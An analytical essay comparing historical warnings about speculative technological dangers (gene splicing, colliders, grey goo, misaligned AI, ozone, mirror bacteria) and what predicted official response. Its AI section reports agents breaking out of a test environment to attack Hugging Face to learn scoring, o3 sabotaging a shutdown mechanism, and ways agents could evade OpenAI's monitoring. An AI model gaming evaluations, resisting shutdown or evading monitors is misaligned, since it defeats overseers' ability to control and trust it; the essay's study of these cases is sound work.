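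A chapter in a 1994 book on the hazard of comet and asteroid impacts, excerpted in Cosmic Tusk's *Adults in Charge?*, argued that anyone who wanted governments to spend serious money would have to overcome the "giggle factor". Robert Park, who later compared Wagner to Don Quixote, co-wrote the chapter. It also predicted that a comet then heading for Jupiter would educate the public without terrorizing anyone.

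The comet, Shoemaker–Levy 9, had broken into more than 20 pieces, which struck Jupiter over several days in July 1994. The largest hit with the force of six million megatons of TNT, according to Scientific American's *The Comet That Battered Jupiter, and Shook Congress*. That is about 240 times the combined yield of the world's nuclear weapons at its peak. The impacts left dark marks as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. Lindley Johnson, an Air Force officer, had met with skepticism when he published a paper on deflecting asteroids earlier that year. He told Smithsonian magazine, in *Defenders of the Planet*, that the event "made [believers] out of a lot of folks". Brown's committee asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, all the comets and asteroids more than a kilometer wide that cross the Earth's orbit.

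The comet added little to the evidence about impacts on Earth, since astronomers already knew that large objects strike planets, and Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times as often as Earth. But it gave Yeomans and his colleagues an answer to the question about the last impact.

Even so, funding came slowly. In August 1995 NASA sent Congress a plan for a ten-year search costing about $60 million, but recommended against starting it because of budget pressure. Congress held no hearings on the plan. Interest revived only in 1998, after astronomers mistakenly announced that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028 and Hollywood released two films about impacts. NASA had found most of the large asteroids by 2011, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small one and measurably changed its orbit.

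Few people who warn about a new technology can hope for such a demonstration, large enough to end the ridicule but too far away to hurt anyone. In the four disputes, the nearest equivalent is probably the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers without causing a catastrophe. The White House accord followed about two months later.

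## Whether the concerns proved warranted

None of the four disputes has had a test as clear as the comet impact on Jupiter. Biologists gave altered bacteria to mice, and physicists have run colliders for a quarter of a century without a disaster, but nobody has built Drexler's replicators or an AI system that outperforms people at nearly everything. Any of these concerns could still have been reasonable given what people knew when they raised it.

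### Gene splicing after Falmouth

Grace notes that the scientists at Asilomar probably lacked the knowledge of infectious disease needed to judge the danger from altered bacteria. In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most gene splicers used. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, by the NIH official Talbot, reports that they agreed K-12 was harmless and that adding DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. K-12 came from a hospital patient in the 1920s, and half a century in laboratories had left it poorly suited to the human gut. To start an epidemic, a bacterium must settle in the gut, withstand the body's defenses and reach new hosts, which takes many genes working together. A typical experiment added at most one gene to the thousands already there.

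This still left open whether viral DNA could get out of the bacteria and into an animal's cells. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH tested that with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumors in rodents. They put the virus's complete DNA into a weakened form of K-12, gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and checked the mice for infection. The NIH's own rules required them to work at P4, the highest level of containment. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, wrote in a memoir that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

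The group published its results in *Science* in March 1979. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice, by mouth or by injection. The researchers also put the DNA into a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Phages carrying two copies joined end to end did infect mice when injected. A mouse cell can recover a complete ring of viral DNA from a double copy, whereas a single copy is interrupted by the phage's own DNA. Even so, the group concluded that polyoma DNA cloned in K-12 was many orders of magnitude less hazardous to mice than the virus itself.

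By then the NIH had relaxed its guidelines. The revision of December 22, 1978, lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the safest kinds. It also included a procedure for further changes, which the NIH made about every three months. The philosopher LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that by about 1982 local institutions handled what little oversight remained. Some of the Asilomar organizers had wanted to go faster and make the remaining rules voluntary.

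The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) that the interests of governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public did more to end the dispute than any answer to the technical questions. She objects that officials had narrowed a broad question about gene splicing to one about a single weakened bacterium. Her evidence includes the transcript of a 1976 meeting at which NIH scientists planned the polyoma test. One scientist there said that using known pathogens would take them "politically in the wrong direction even though scientifically it does make more sense". Another remarked, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". The environmental writer Donella Meadows quoted both remarks in a column for Grist.

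These quotations are damaging. A test with hardy, infectious bacteria would have been more informative, because if those had failed to infect the mice, the weakened ones almost certainly would have too. The NIH could reply that its rules required most researchers to use K-12, so that strain's safety mattered most. That reply holds only while the rules keep researchers from using other strains. Meadows also went too far in claiming that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal, since *Science* published the phage infection results.

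Grace reports that the weakened strain turned out to be hardier than biologists had believed. In late 1979, critics of the next round of exemptions pointed out that it had survived in human volunteers better than predicted. They added that nobody had tested whether it passed genes to the anaerobes, the most common bacteria in the gut.

Later experience is better evidence on the broader question than the polyoma experiments. Talbot wrote that by 1983, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated harm. According to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of such research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen. This record is persuasive because it includes so many separate trials and because plenty of people would have survived an outbreak to report it. It is weaker evidence about cancers that might take decades to appear,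 and little evidence about experiments that the rules prohibited.

The danger that biologists described in 1974 was probably not real, at least for ordinary experiments. It is harder to say whether they should have known this. Grace found that scientists still disagree, and knows of no strong argument for safety that the biologists of 1975 should have noticed. They did not know, for instance, that DNA often moves between organisms in nature, which makes the combinations made in laboratories less novel.

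Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, proposed judging the concerns raised at Asilomar without mentioning that the feared accidents never happened or how much good the research has done, because the participants knew neither. By that standard their concern looks reasonable, since they knew that microbes had infected laboratory workers before and had no firm basis for estimating the new risk. Walters thinks the episode set research back by two or three years at most. That was a substantial loss for the scientists and for patients who needed the resulting drugs, but a modest one compared with an epidemic.

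### Seventeen years without a disaster

The Large Hadron Collider first collided protons in November 2009, and 17 years later the Earth is still here. This proves much less than it seems to. Suppose someone starts with even odds between two hypotheses: that the collider has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the Earth each year, and that it has no chance of doing so. If the first is true, the probability of 17 safe years is 0.99^17, or about 84 per cent. If the second is true, it is 100 per cent. After 17 safe years, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis is

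0.84 / (0.84 + 1) ≈ 0.46

The odds have moved only from 50–50 to 46–54, although a 1 per cent yearly risk of killing everyone would be appalling.

| Supposed risk per year | Chance of 17 safe years | Probability of this risk afterward, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 14% |
| 1% | 84% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 49.6% |
| 1 in a million | 99.998% | 49.9996% |

Kent and the collider's defenders were mostly arguing about risks smaller than any in the table, and a safe record provides almost no evidence about risks that small. It would take about 290 safe years to lower the probability of even the 1 per cent hypothesis from 50 to 5 per cent.

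The table may also overstate the evidence that the collider is safe. If it had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be left to notice, so anyone who checks its record will find that it has been safe. Some philosophers say that people who were alive in 2009 could have died and didn't, so their survival is ordinary evidence and the table is right. Others say that people learn nothing from an observation if it is the only one they could have made, which would leave the odds at 50–50. The disagreement hardly matters here, because 17 years is weak evidence at best.

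On the ordinary view, survival is strong evidence against a confident prediction of doom. The Earth has survived for more than five years since the collider came close to full energy in 2015, which counts against Rössler's estimate of how long the planet might last.

Astronomical evidence, such as the white dwarfs that Giddings and Mangano identified, is much stronger than the collider's own record. The natural experiments have gone on for billions of years, and people would survive the destruction of a distant star and could notice that it was missing.

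The Brookhaven committee also considered a vacuum transition, in which a collision would tip empty space into a more stable state. The change would spread outward at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Astronomers could not look for places where this had already happened, since the destruction would arrive almost as soon as the light that revealed it. AI Impacts reports that the committee put the probability of such an event at Brookhaven below 2 × 10^−36, reasoning that countless cosmic-ray collisions had occurred and people were still here. AI Impacts questions this bound because it seems to ignore that only survivors could make that observation. Tegmark and Bostrom later avoided this problem by arguing from how late the Earth formed, but their limit is far weaker, at 10^−12 a year.

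The danger from colliders was almost certainly not real. It was still reasonable to ask about it in 1999, because the Brookhaven collider was nearly finished and no one had published a review of whether it could cause a disaster. AI Impacts thinks reviews appeared only because of unexpected press attention. In 2001 physicists predicted that the next collider might make black holes, which justified asking again. Since 2008, a reasonable critic has needed to find a specific fault in the published arguments, as Plaga tried to do.

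### A machine nobody has built

The grey goo warning remains untested. Drexler described what free-living replicators might do if somebody built them, and nobody has. The absence of a disaster since 1986 is therefore no evidence that such machines would be safe.

The warning combines two claims: that people could build such an assembler, and that it would outgrow living things once it escaped. No one has built one so far, which is some evidence against the first claim, but this doesn't show that an assembler is impossible, since few researchers have tried to build one.

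Bacteria provide some indirect evidence about the second claim. They copy themselves in as little as 20 minutes and have had billions of years to cover the planet, but they run short of food, poison themselves with waste and get eaten. An artificial replicator would face some of the same limits, including the heat that Freitas calculated. But evolution can only modify what already exists, so its failure to produce grey goo doesn't show that an engineer would fail too.

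Whether the danger is real is thus still undecided, and may remain so. If manufacturers can do everything they want with fixed factories, as Drexler and Phoenix argued in 2004, nobody will have a good reason to build the machine that would settle the question. It was reasonable in 2000 to want the subject studied, because Drexler had described a mechanism in some detail and no one had shown that it broke a physical law, but this evidence gave little support for halting all nanotechnology.

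### The AI warning, claim by claim

Nobody can yet say whether the danger from AI is real. But the warning depends on several claims, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of them much more than others.

The claim that AI might exceed human abilities, including the ability to design better AI, has gained the most support. In an early 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. But by late 2026, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Recursive self-improvement, a thought experiment in 1965, is therefore now something that evaluators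 try to measure. The estimate doesn't show that the process will keep accelerating, and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, supports the claim that AI systems may pursue goals other than the intended ones. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

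The incident was close to what people had warned about for decades, that a system would pursue a measure of success in ways its makers never wanted. This holds even if, as a skeptic could say, agents in a hacking test may simply have hacked too much. The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting ambitions of their own, because an interest in how a test is scored gives an agent no obvious reason to want power after the test ends.

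The evidence that AI systems will resist human control is mixed. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 trials, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task. This suggests that the resistance came from unclear instructions rather than a drive to survive.

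There is better evidence that people are bad at monitoring AI systems. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and learned that when the test began, the company was not monitoring one important stage of training at all. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to that stage for its most capable models. These gaps would matter a great deal if an agent tried to escape notice, but they don't show that any agent would.

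No direct evidence shows that a loss of control would be permanent or fatal. The closest thing to an independent judgment of the present danger is METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or the training meant to align the models. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

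A safety case that depends on limited capabilities will no longer hold if capabilities keep growing. The 1999 assurance about black holes became outdated in a similar way, but physicists had time to replace it before the next collider ran. AI developers need to replace their argument while the models are improving, and judging by METR's review, they don't yet seem to have a good replacement.

Most of the disagreement about extinction now concerns whether people could correct or stop a system that had gone wrong. The skeptic who gave the three premises of the AI argument probabilities of 50, 20 and 5 per cent arrived at a combined probability of 0.5 per cent. If he raises the first to 95 and the second to 60 because of the events of 2026, the result is still just under 3 per cent, because he gives only a 5 per cent chance to the third premise, that people would fail to keep control.

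The break-in also gave the courts an actual event to consider, not just a forecast. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. When the collider's opponents sued, they had only a speculative fear, which an appeals court told them was not an injury. California still has to prove its case, and even a victory would establish only that OpenAI should have foreseen this kind of attack, not that AI could cause human extinction.

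The concern about AI is nevertheless hard to call unreasonable now. People who raised it in 1951 had only a fairly loose argument, but by 2026 they can cite systems that help build their successors and agents that have escaped the environments their developers meant to keep them in. This evidence doesn't make the worst outcome likely, but it easily justifies studying the danger and probably justifies some restraint.

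### When precaution hides the danger

If OpenAI and its competitors improve their safeguards and nothing like the break-in happens again, some people will mistakenly conclude that the danger was exaggerated. Successful precautions always carry this risk, because they prevent the accidents that would have shown they were needed.

Suppose a danger has an even chance of being real and, if real, a 90 per cent chance of causing an obvious accident within ten years. If nobody takes precautions, a decade without an accident reduces the probability that the danger is real from 50 to about 9 per cent. If people take precautions that prevent 95 per cent of the accidents, a decade without one is very likely whether or not the danger is real, so it reduces the probability only to about 49 per cent. The precautions make the public much safer, but they leave it with almost no new evidence about whether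 the danger is real.

The Y2K bug arose because many older computers stored years as two digits, and programmers feared that they would fail when 1999 turned into 2000. Governments and companies spent enormous sums on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the problem had been a hoax, while others credited the repairs. Italy and other countries that had done much less also had few failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, although these countries benefited from software that others had fixed. Comparing places that took different precautions is one of the few ways to estimate what would have happened without them.

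A second way is to remove precautions gradually. The NIH did this from 1978 on, and each time it eased the rules without an accident, it learned more than it would have from another year under the strictest ones. A third is to create the danger deliberately, on a small scale and behind strong barriers, as Rowe and Martin did. Neither method would be wise for a machine whose first failure might destroy the Earth. For AI, METR's approach is more useful than counting months without a disaster, because METR examines why nothing terrible has happened. If the reason is that the models are too weak, the calm will probably end as they improve.

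The existence of precautions also does not show that they prevented anything. Grace imagines dangerous organisms escaping from laboratories about once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules would halve the harm from an organism that causes only a brief stomach ache, but they would delay the disaster by only about a month if the organism could destroy civilization. The Asilomar rules might have failed in this way if the worst fears had been true.

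### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

People who distrust warnings often say that most of them turn out to be false. The European Environment Agency tried to check this in a series of reports on the history of hazards. For the first volume, its editors asked industry representatives for cases in which precautions had proved needless, but received none they considered suitable. The trade publication edie reported in *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* that the agency was thinking of examining the Y2K bug later. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms themselves by searching the literature and interviewing experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They collected 88 cases and accepted only four as false alarms.

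The other 84 did not qualify as false alarms, for different reasons. Two books had dismissed the danger from acid rain, for example, but an American government program found in 1996 that the rain had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests, so Hansen and Tickner counted the danger as real. They considered the evidence on mobile phones and brain cancer unsettled. They excluded the supposed link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because no government had restricted the vaccine, although the alarm was clearly false.

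Because the study excludes such cases, it can't show how often warnings are wrong. Under the same rule, fears of colliders and grey goo could never count as false alarms, because neither led to regulation. Gene splicing might well count, since the NIH restricted it and later evidence made people highly confident that ordinary experiments were safe.

A critic writing for Cambridge Network complained that the definition makes false alarms rare, and that Hansen and Tickner's judgments of confidence were subjective. The criticism is partly fair, since good evidence of safety is hard to get. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. If all of the roughly 29 unsettled cases prove harmless, the share of false alarms on the list will rise from about 5 per cent to about 38 per cent. But the critics who compiled the original lists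 made the opposite mistake, by treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions. Their figures don't establish the comparison. Critics of regulation had picked the cases, so the study measured only how often those critics were right. Measuring the rate of false alarms would require a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out.

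Even a better list of this kind would be a poor guide to speculative dangers. Scientists can study most of the 88 alleged hazards in animals or in large groups of exposed people. Toxicologists have examined thousands of chemicals and know roughly what to expect of the next one, but there is no comparable set of past cases for strangelets or superintelligence.

AI Impacts searched for occasions when scientists considered whether their research might end the world, and found five. In three of them, the atomic bomb, gene splicing and the Brookhaven collider, the feared catastrophe did not happen. The other two, messages to extraterrestrials and AI, are unresolved. Like the collider's safety record, the three safe outcomes are less reassuring than they seem, because nobody would have been left to list a warning that was both true and ignored.

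## What predicted attention and what predicted truth

Four disputes are too few to estimate how often such warnings are false. Comparing them can still suggest why people acted on some warnings and ignored others, and whether the same features made a warning more likely to be true. They may not have, since biologists halted work over an epidemic that probably could not have happened.

### Eleven reasons for Asilomar

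Grace collected eleven factors that participants and observers thought had mattered at Asilomar. The main funder cooperated, and the field was small, which the astronomer Martin Rees suspects made agreement easier. Scientists feared lawsuits, and they feared that Congress would take control if they did nothing. An earlier meeting had already alerted them to the hazards of tumor viruses. The organizers kept to scientific questions and let journalists in, so the meeting didn't look secretive. The program covered new research as well as the risks, which Berg thought kept people engaged. Outside the meeting, the Vietnam War had made scientists think about their responsibilities, and the film *The Andromeda Strain* had given the public a picture of a runaway germ.

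The remaining factor, commercial involvement, had mixed effects. Berg believes people later lost interest in banning the research because it might lead to profitable products. But companies had strong incentives and more money to spend on safety, so they followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, even though the guidelines did not bind them.

Grace warns that such judgments are subjective. A single case also can't show which factors mattered, because anything that came before a success can look like a cause. For example, the funder's cooperation helps explain why researchers obeyed the 1976 guidelines, but they apparently also obeyed the 1974 moratorium, which nobody enforced. Finding out whether a factor matters requires looking at disputes that lacked it.

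### The four disputes compared

Some of Grace's factors, such as the meeting's program, have no counterpart in the other disputes. Others have counterparts when stated more broadly. For example, a small field with one main funder is a case where few actors have to agree. The table compares the disputes on seven such features, and several of its entries are debatable.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Self-replicating nanomachines | Particle colliders | Misaligned AI |
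|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders raised the alarm | Yes | Partly: Drexler promoted machines that no laboratory was building | No | Yes |
| Someone could stop a specific act | Yes: two kinds of experiment | No: nobody was close to building one | Yes: switching on one machine | Partly: training the largest models, though "largest" keeps changing |
| Restraint was cheap | Yes, for a few months | Yes for free replicators, no for all nanotechnology | Fairly for a delay, no for a permanent halt | No |
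| Few actors had to agree | Partly: many laboratories, one main funder | No | Yes: one laboratory and its funders | Partly: few companies, but in rival countries |
| Tests of the mechanism were possible soon | Yes, in mice | No | Partly, through astronomy | Partly: for misbehavior, not for extinction |
| Rivals or investors pressed on | Hardly, at first | Yes, in nanotechnology generally | No rivals, but heavy sunk costs | Yes |
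| Eminent scientists opposed the warning | A few | Yes | Nearly all who spoke | Some |
| *Time from public warning to official study* | Under a year | About 17 years | Weeks | 65 years |
| *Strongest response* | Binding rules | Study | Study | Binding rules, but no general halt |

Officials studied all four dangers, so no feature in the table can explain why some warnings lead to a study and others don't. The time they took is more informative. They reviewed gene splicing and colliders within a year. In both cases someone was about to run a particular experiment or switch on a particular machine, so officials knew what to review and by when. A warning did not need support from insiders or eminent scientists to get a quick review. Brookhaven's review came fastest, although outsiders had prompted it and most physicists thought the fear was baseless.

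Voluntary restraint followed only in gene splicing and, on a much smaller scale, in AI, the two disputes in which insiders clearly raised the alarm. The overlap is partly true by definition, since only the people doing the work can voluntarily stop it. Having few actors and a clearly defined act was not enough to produce restraint. At Brookhaven, one laboratory could have postponed switching on one machine, but didn't because the people in charge saw no danger.

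Insiders have reasons not to see danger in their own work. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed scientists calling their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who phoned Berg to object to the SV40 experiment, said he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own research. Insiders therefore seldom raise an alarm, which may be one reason their colleagues listen when they do.

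Cost and competition seem to affect how much people give up more than whether they give up anything. Biologists everywhere postponed two kinds of experiment for about seven months. Anthropic, which had investors and close rivals, postponed one model by at least six weeks.

Gene splicing and AI are also the only two disputes that led to binding rules, so the table can't show what turns voluntary restraint into rules. It is evidence against the idea that commercial pressure prevents regulation, because the European Union imposed duties on AI developers during an investment boom. However, those duties did not stop anyone from training a model. A profession can also bind its members without a law. Sundaram describes how a leading AI conference in 2020 began requiring authors to discuss the ethical and social consequences of their work.

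Opposition from eminent scientists fits the outcomes about as well as insider alarm does. Officials did no more than study the dangers when nearly every prominent physicist dismissed the collider fears, or when a Nobel laureate led the criticism of the grey goo scenario. But when leading insiders raise an alarm, eminent scientists are already divided, so four cases are too few to tell which feature matters more.

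The possibility of testing a danger early does not explain why people first acted on it. The NIH published its mouse experiments five years after the moratorium began and three years after it issued its guidelines, so the results could only help to justify relaxing the rules.

### Signs that a warning was true

The table shows that some features are poor guides to whether a danger is real, but it can't show what true warnings have in common, because none of the four dangers has yet proved real. Insiders raised the alarm about gene splicing, but the danger was probably not real. Eminent scientists dismissed the collider fears and were almost certainly right, though their early arguments were weaker than they claimed. Insider alarm and easy restraint help explain whether people will act, but neither affects whether the danger is real.

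It is more useful to ask whether something like the feared event has already happened in nature. This worked well for colliders once physicists found a close enough match. The Moon's survival was a poor match, and the survival of dense white dwarfs was a much better one. For gene splicing, the precedents conflicted. Biologists knew that mutant organisms were usually feeble, which was reassuring, but also that a species carried to a new continent can overrun it. Grace mentions both, and nobody in 1975 could say which was the better comparison. There is no close natural precedent for a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

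Independent checking was a better guide to the truth than the confidence of the people in charge. Kent's criticism led the Brookhaven committee to withdraw its reassuring descriptions of weak bounds. The colliders' safety case later grew stronger, partly because critics had attacked it. For AI, METR's outside reviewers agreed that the present risk was probably low but found the company's reasons inadequate. Nobody has checked the grey goo scenario with experiments.

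The evidence for a danger may also grow or shrink as the technology advances. For gene splicing, it shrank quickly after 1977. For colliders, it grew in 2001, when physicists predicted that the next collider might make black holes, and shrank after the work on white dwarfs. For AI, it has grown since 2025, and for grey goo it has hardly changed. The direction of change looks promising as a test of whether a danger is real, but it would have failed badly in a case outside these four.

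### The ozone warning of 1974

In June 1974, a month before Berg and his colleagues asked for their moratorium, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland reasoned that they would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. Each atom (Cl) could then destroy ozone (O₃) in a cycle:

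Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom isn't used up when it destroys ozone, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The danger was speculative when Molina and Rowland described it, because nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

Neither man worked for the industry that made CFCs, and its spokesmen scorned the theory. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful, which left the burden of proof on the critics. The National Academy of Sciences studied the danger and largely supported the theory in 1976, and the United States banned most spray cans that used CFCs in 1978. Binding rules can therefore follow an alarm from outside the industry, although the four disputes might have led one to expect only a study.

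The cost of restraint explains more. Manufacturers could easily replace CFCs in deodorant cans with other propellants or a pump, but they had no ready substitute for many refrigerators and air conditioners, and those uses continued. A CFC molecule does the same damage whether it comes from a deodorant or a refrigerator, so the danger can't explain why regulators treated the products differently. This is better evidence that cost matters than a comparison between, say, gene splicing and colliders, which differ in many other ways.

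In the ozone case, a natural precedent was a poor guide to the truth. People who doubted the theory that CFCs destroy ozone pointed out that volcanoes and sea spray release huge amounts of chlorine and the ozone layer had survived. But most of that chlorine is in compounds that dissolve in water, so rain washes it out before it gets very high, whereas CFCs hardly dissolve at all. Like the Moon in the collider debate, the precedent did not match the feared event in the one respect that mattered.

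The trend in the estimates was even more misleading. In 1976 the Academy estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer. Its estimate rose to about 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to 5–9 per cent in 1982 and 2–4 per cent in 1984. Anyone following these figures would have concluded that the danger was fading. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The Academy's calculations had left out reactions on icy clouds in the polar stratosphere, which release chlorine in a form that destroys ozone very quickly.

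Independent checks were the best predictor of whether a warning was true. In the case of CFCs, laboratory chemists measured the reactions thought to destroy ozone, and other researchers found chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. In 1987, research aircraft over Antarctica found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide was highest. That September, before scientists had announced those results, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production. DuPont did not agree to phase out the gases until 1988.

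A shrinking estimate of a speculative danger means little if it comes only from revised calculations. The reassurance about gene splicing rested on better evidence, including animal experiments and years of work in thousands of laboratories.

### The mirror bacteria warning of 2024

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse every such molecule. In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that nobody should create one. The 38 scientists described a disaster that could happen in steps:

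1. A mirror bacterium escapes from a laboratory. It could live on nutrients that have no handedness, as ordinary *E. coli* can.
2. It enters people, animals and plants through small breaks in their outer barriers. Ordinary bacteria do this regularly, and immune defenses usually clear them.
3. Those defenses largely fail, because they recognize invaders by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted being cut into the fragments that help trigger an immune response.
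4. The bacterium multiplies and kills its host. Outside, the viruses that normally infect bacteria can't infect it, and many predators can't digest it, so it spreads and evolves.

Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not trust weakened strains of the kind that had reassured the biologists at Asilomar, arguing that once someone had made a safe mirror bacterium, someone else could fairly easily remove its safeguards.

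The warning had nearly every feature that seems to help. Several of its authors were insiders, and most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that two of them, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had once hoped to help create mirror life. The group wanted to prevent a specific act. Restraint meant giving up little, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, without mirror bacteria. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and no company had a product that depended on the work.

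People acted quickly on the warning. The UK government's *Mirror life* summarizes an expert meeting held in January 2025, a month after the warning. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders then said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. By February 2026 no major scientific body had adopted one, which disappointed the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady.

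Binding rules followed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, which, according to a footnote, "includes creation of mirror organisms". Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Like the gene-splicing guidelines of 1976, the policy works through funding, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would take further legislation. The policy also doesn't mention complete mirror genomes or full sets of mirror proteins, whose creation Adamala and colleagues also wanted to prevent.

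The remaining disagreement is largely about those earlier steps. The US National Academies list a mirror ribosome, a machine for making mirror proteins, as a possible red line because it might lead to self-replication. Fady would rather nobody made one, but told Ireland that others want it for manufacturing drugs. People can more easily agree not to build the finished organism, which hardly anyone wants, than to give up a useful tool.

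Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (November 2026) said that nobody had yet created mirror life. RAND, the research institute that published the guide, thinks scientists might manage it in 10 to 30 years. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for international safeguards well before then. Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) quotes the board as finding that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

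Officials seem to respond quickly when a feared act is specific, even if it is not imminent. They responded quickly to gene splicing and colliders, where the feared act was both specific and imminent. Grace found no sign that Asilomar dealt with dangers more than 15 years away, and Baltimore recalled that participants spent little time on anything more than five years off. But mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and officials still responded within weeks.

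Warning against a specific act is not enough either. In 1992 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". Little happened for 32 years. As late as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded 4 million dollars to a team that wanted to build mirror cells and safely deploy them. The act was as specific in 1992 as in 2024, and giving it up was at least as easy. By 2024 the technology was closer, and the warning came with a 300-page technical report and the support of scientists who had wanted to do the work. Those scientists also kept organizing meetings afterward. Any of these might explain why the later warning had more effect.

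Whether mirror life is dangerous remains undecided. It has no precedent in nature. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* explains that evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. The absence of past mirror plagues is therefore not evidence of safety. Asimov Press points out that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report.

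Researchers have only begun to check the warning about mirror bacteria independently. Computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against the bacteria, but Ireland describes the evidence on immune defenses as less certain. Immune systems rely partly on sugars whose handedness varies between species, so they may detect mirror bacteria better than Adamala and colleagues fear. Researchers could test this with mirror molecules, without making a living mirror cell. It would help if some of them had no part in the original warning. Matthew Nicotra, who co-wrote the RAND guide, also signed the 2024 article, so the guide is not a fully separate opinion.

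Mirror life is also an imperfect test of what makes people act, because the people who organized the warning about it knew the history. They discussed the danger at Asilomar in 2025, at a meeting marking the anniversary of the 1975 conference there. If they copied what had worked in 1975, that partly explains why the two cases are similar.

### Why four famous cases can't establish a rule

In a table that compares four disputes on seven features, at least one feature will often match the outcomes by chance. If a coin toss decided each yes or no, a feature's four entries could come out in 16 ways. One of these exactly matches which disputes led to binding rules, and another is the exact opposite, so each feature has a 2 in 16 chance of appearing to explain the outcome. With seven independent features, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (7/8)^7, or about 61 per cent.

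The entries are also debatable. If Drexler counts as an insider, as Freitas clearly was, then insiders raised the alarm about grey goo too, and insider alarm no longer matches restraint. Someone who knows how a dispute ended may unintentionally fill in doubtful entries to fit the outcome.

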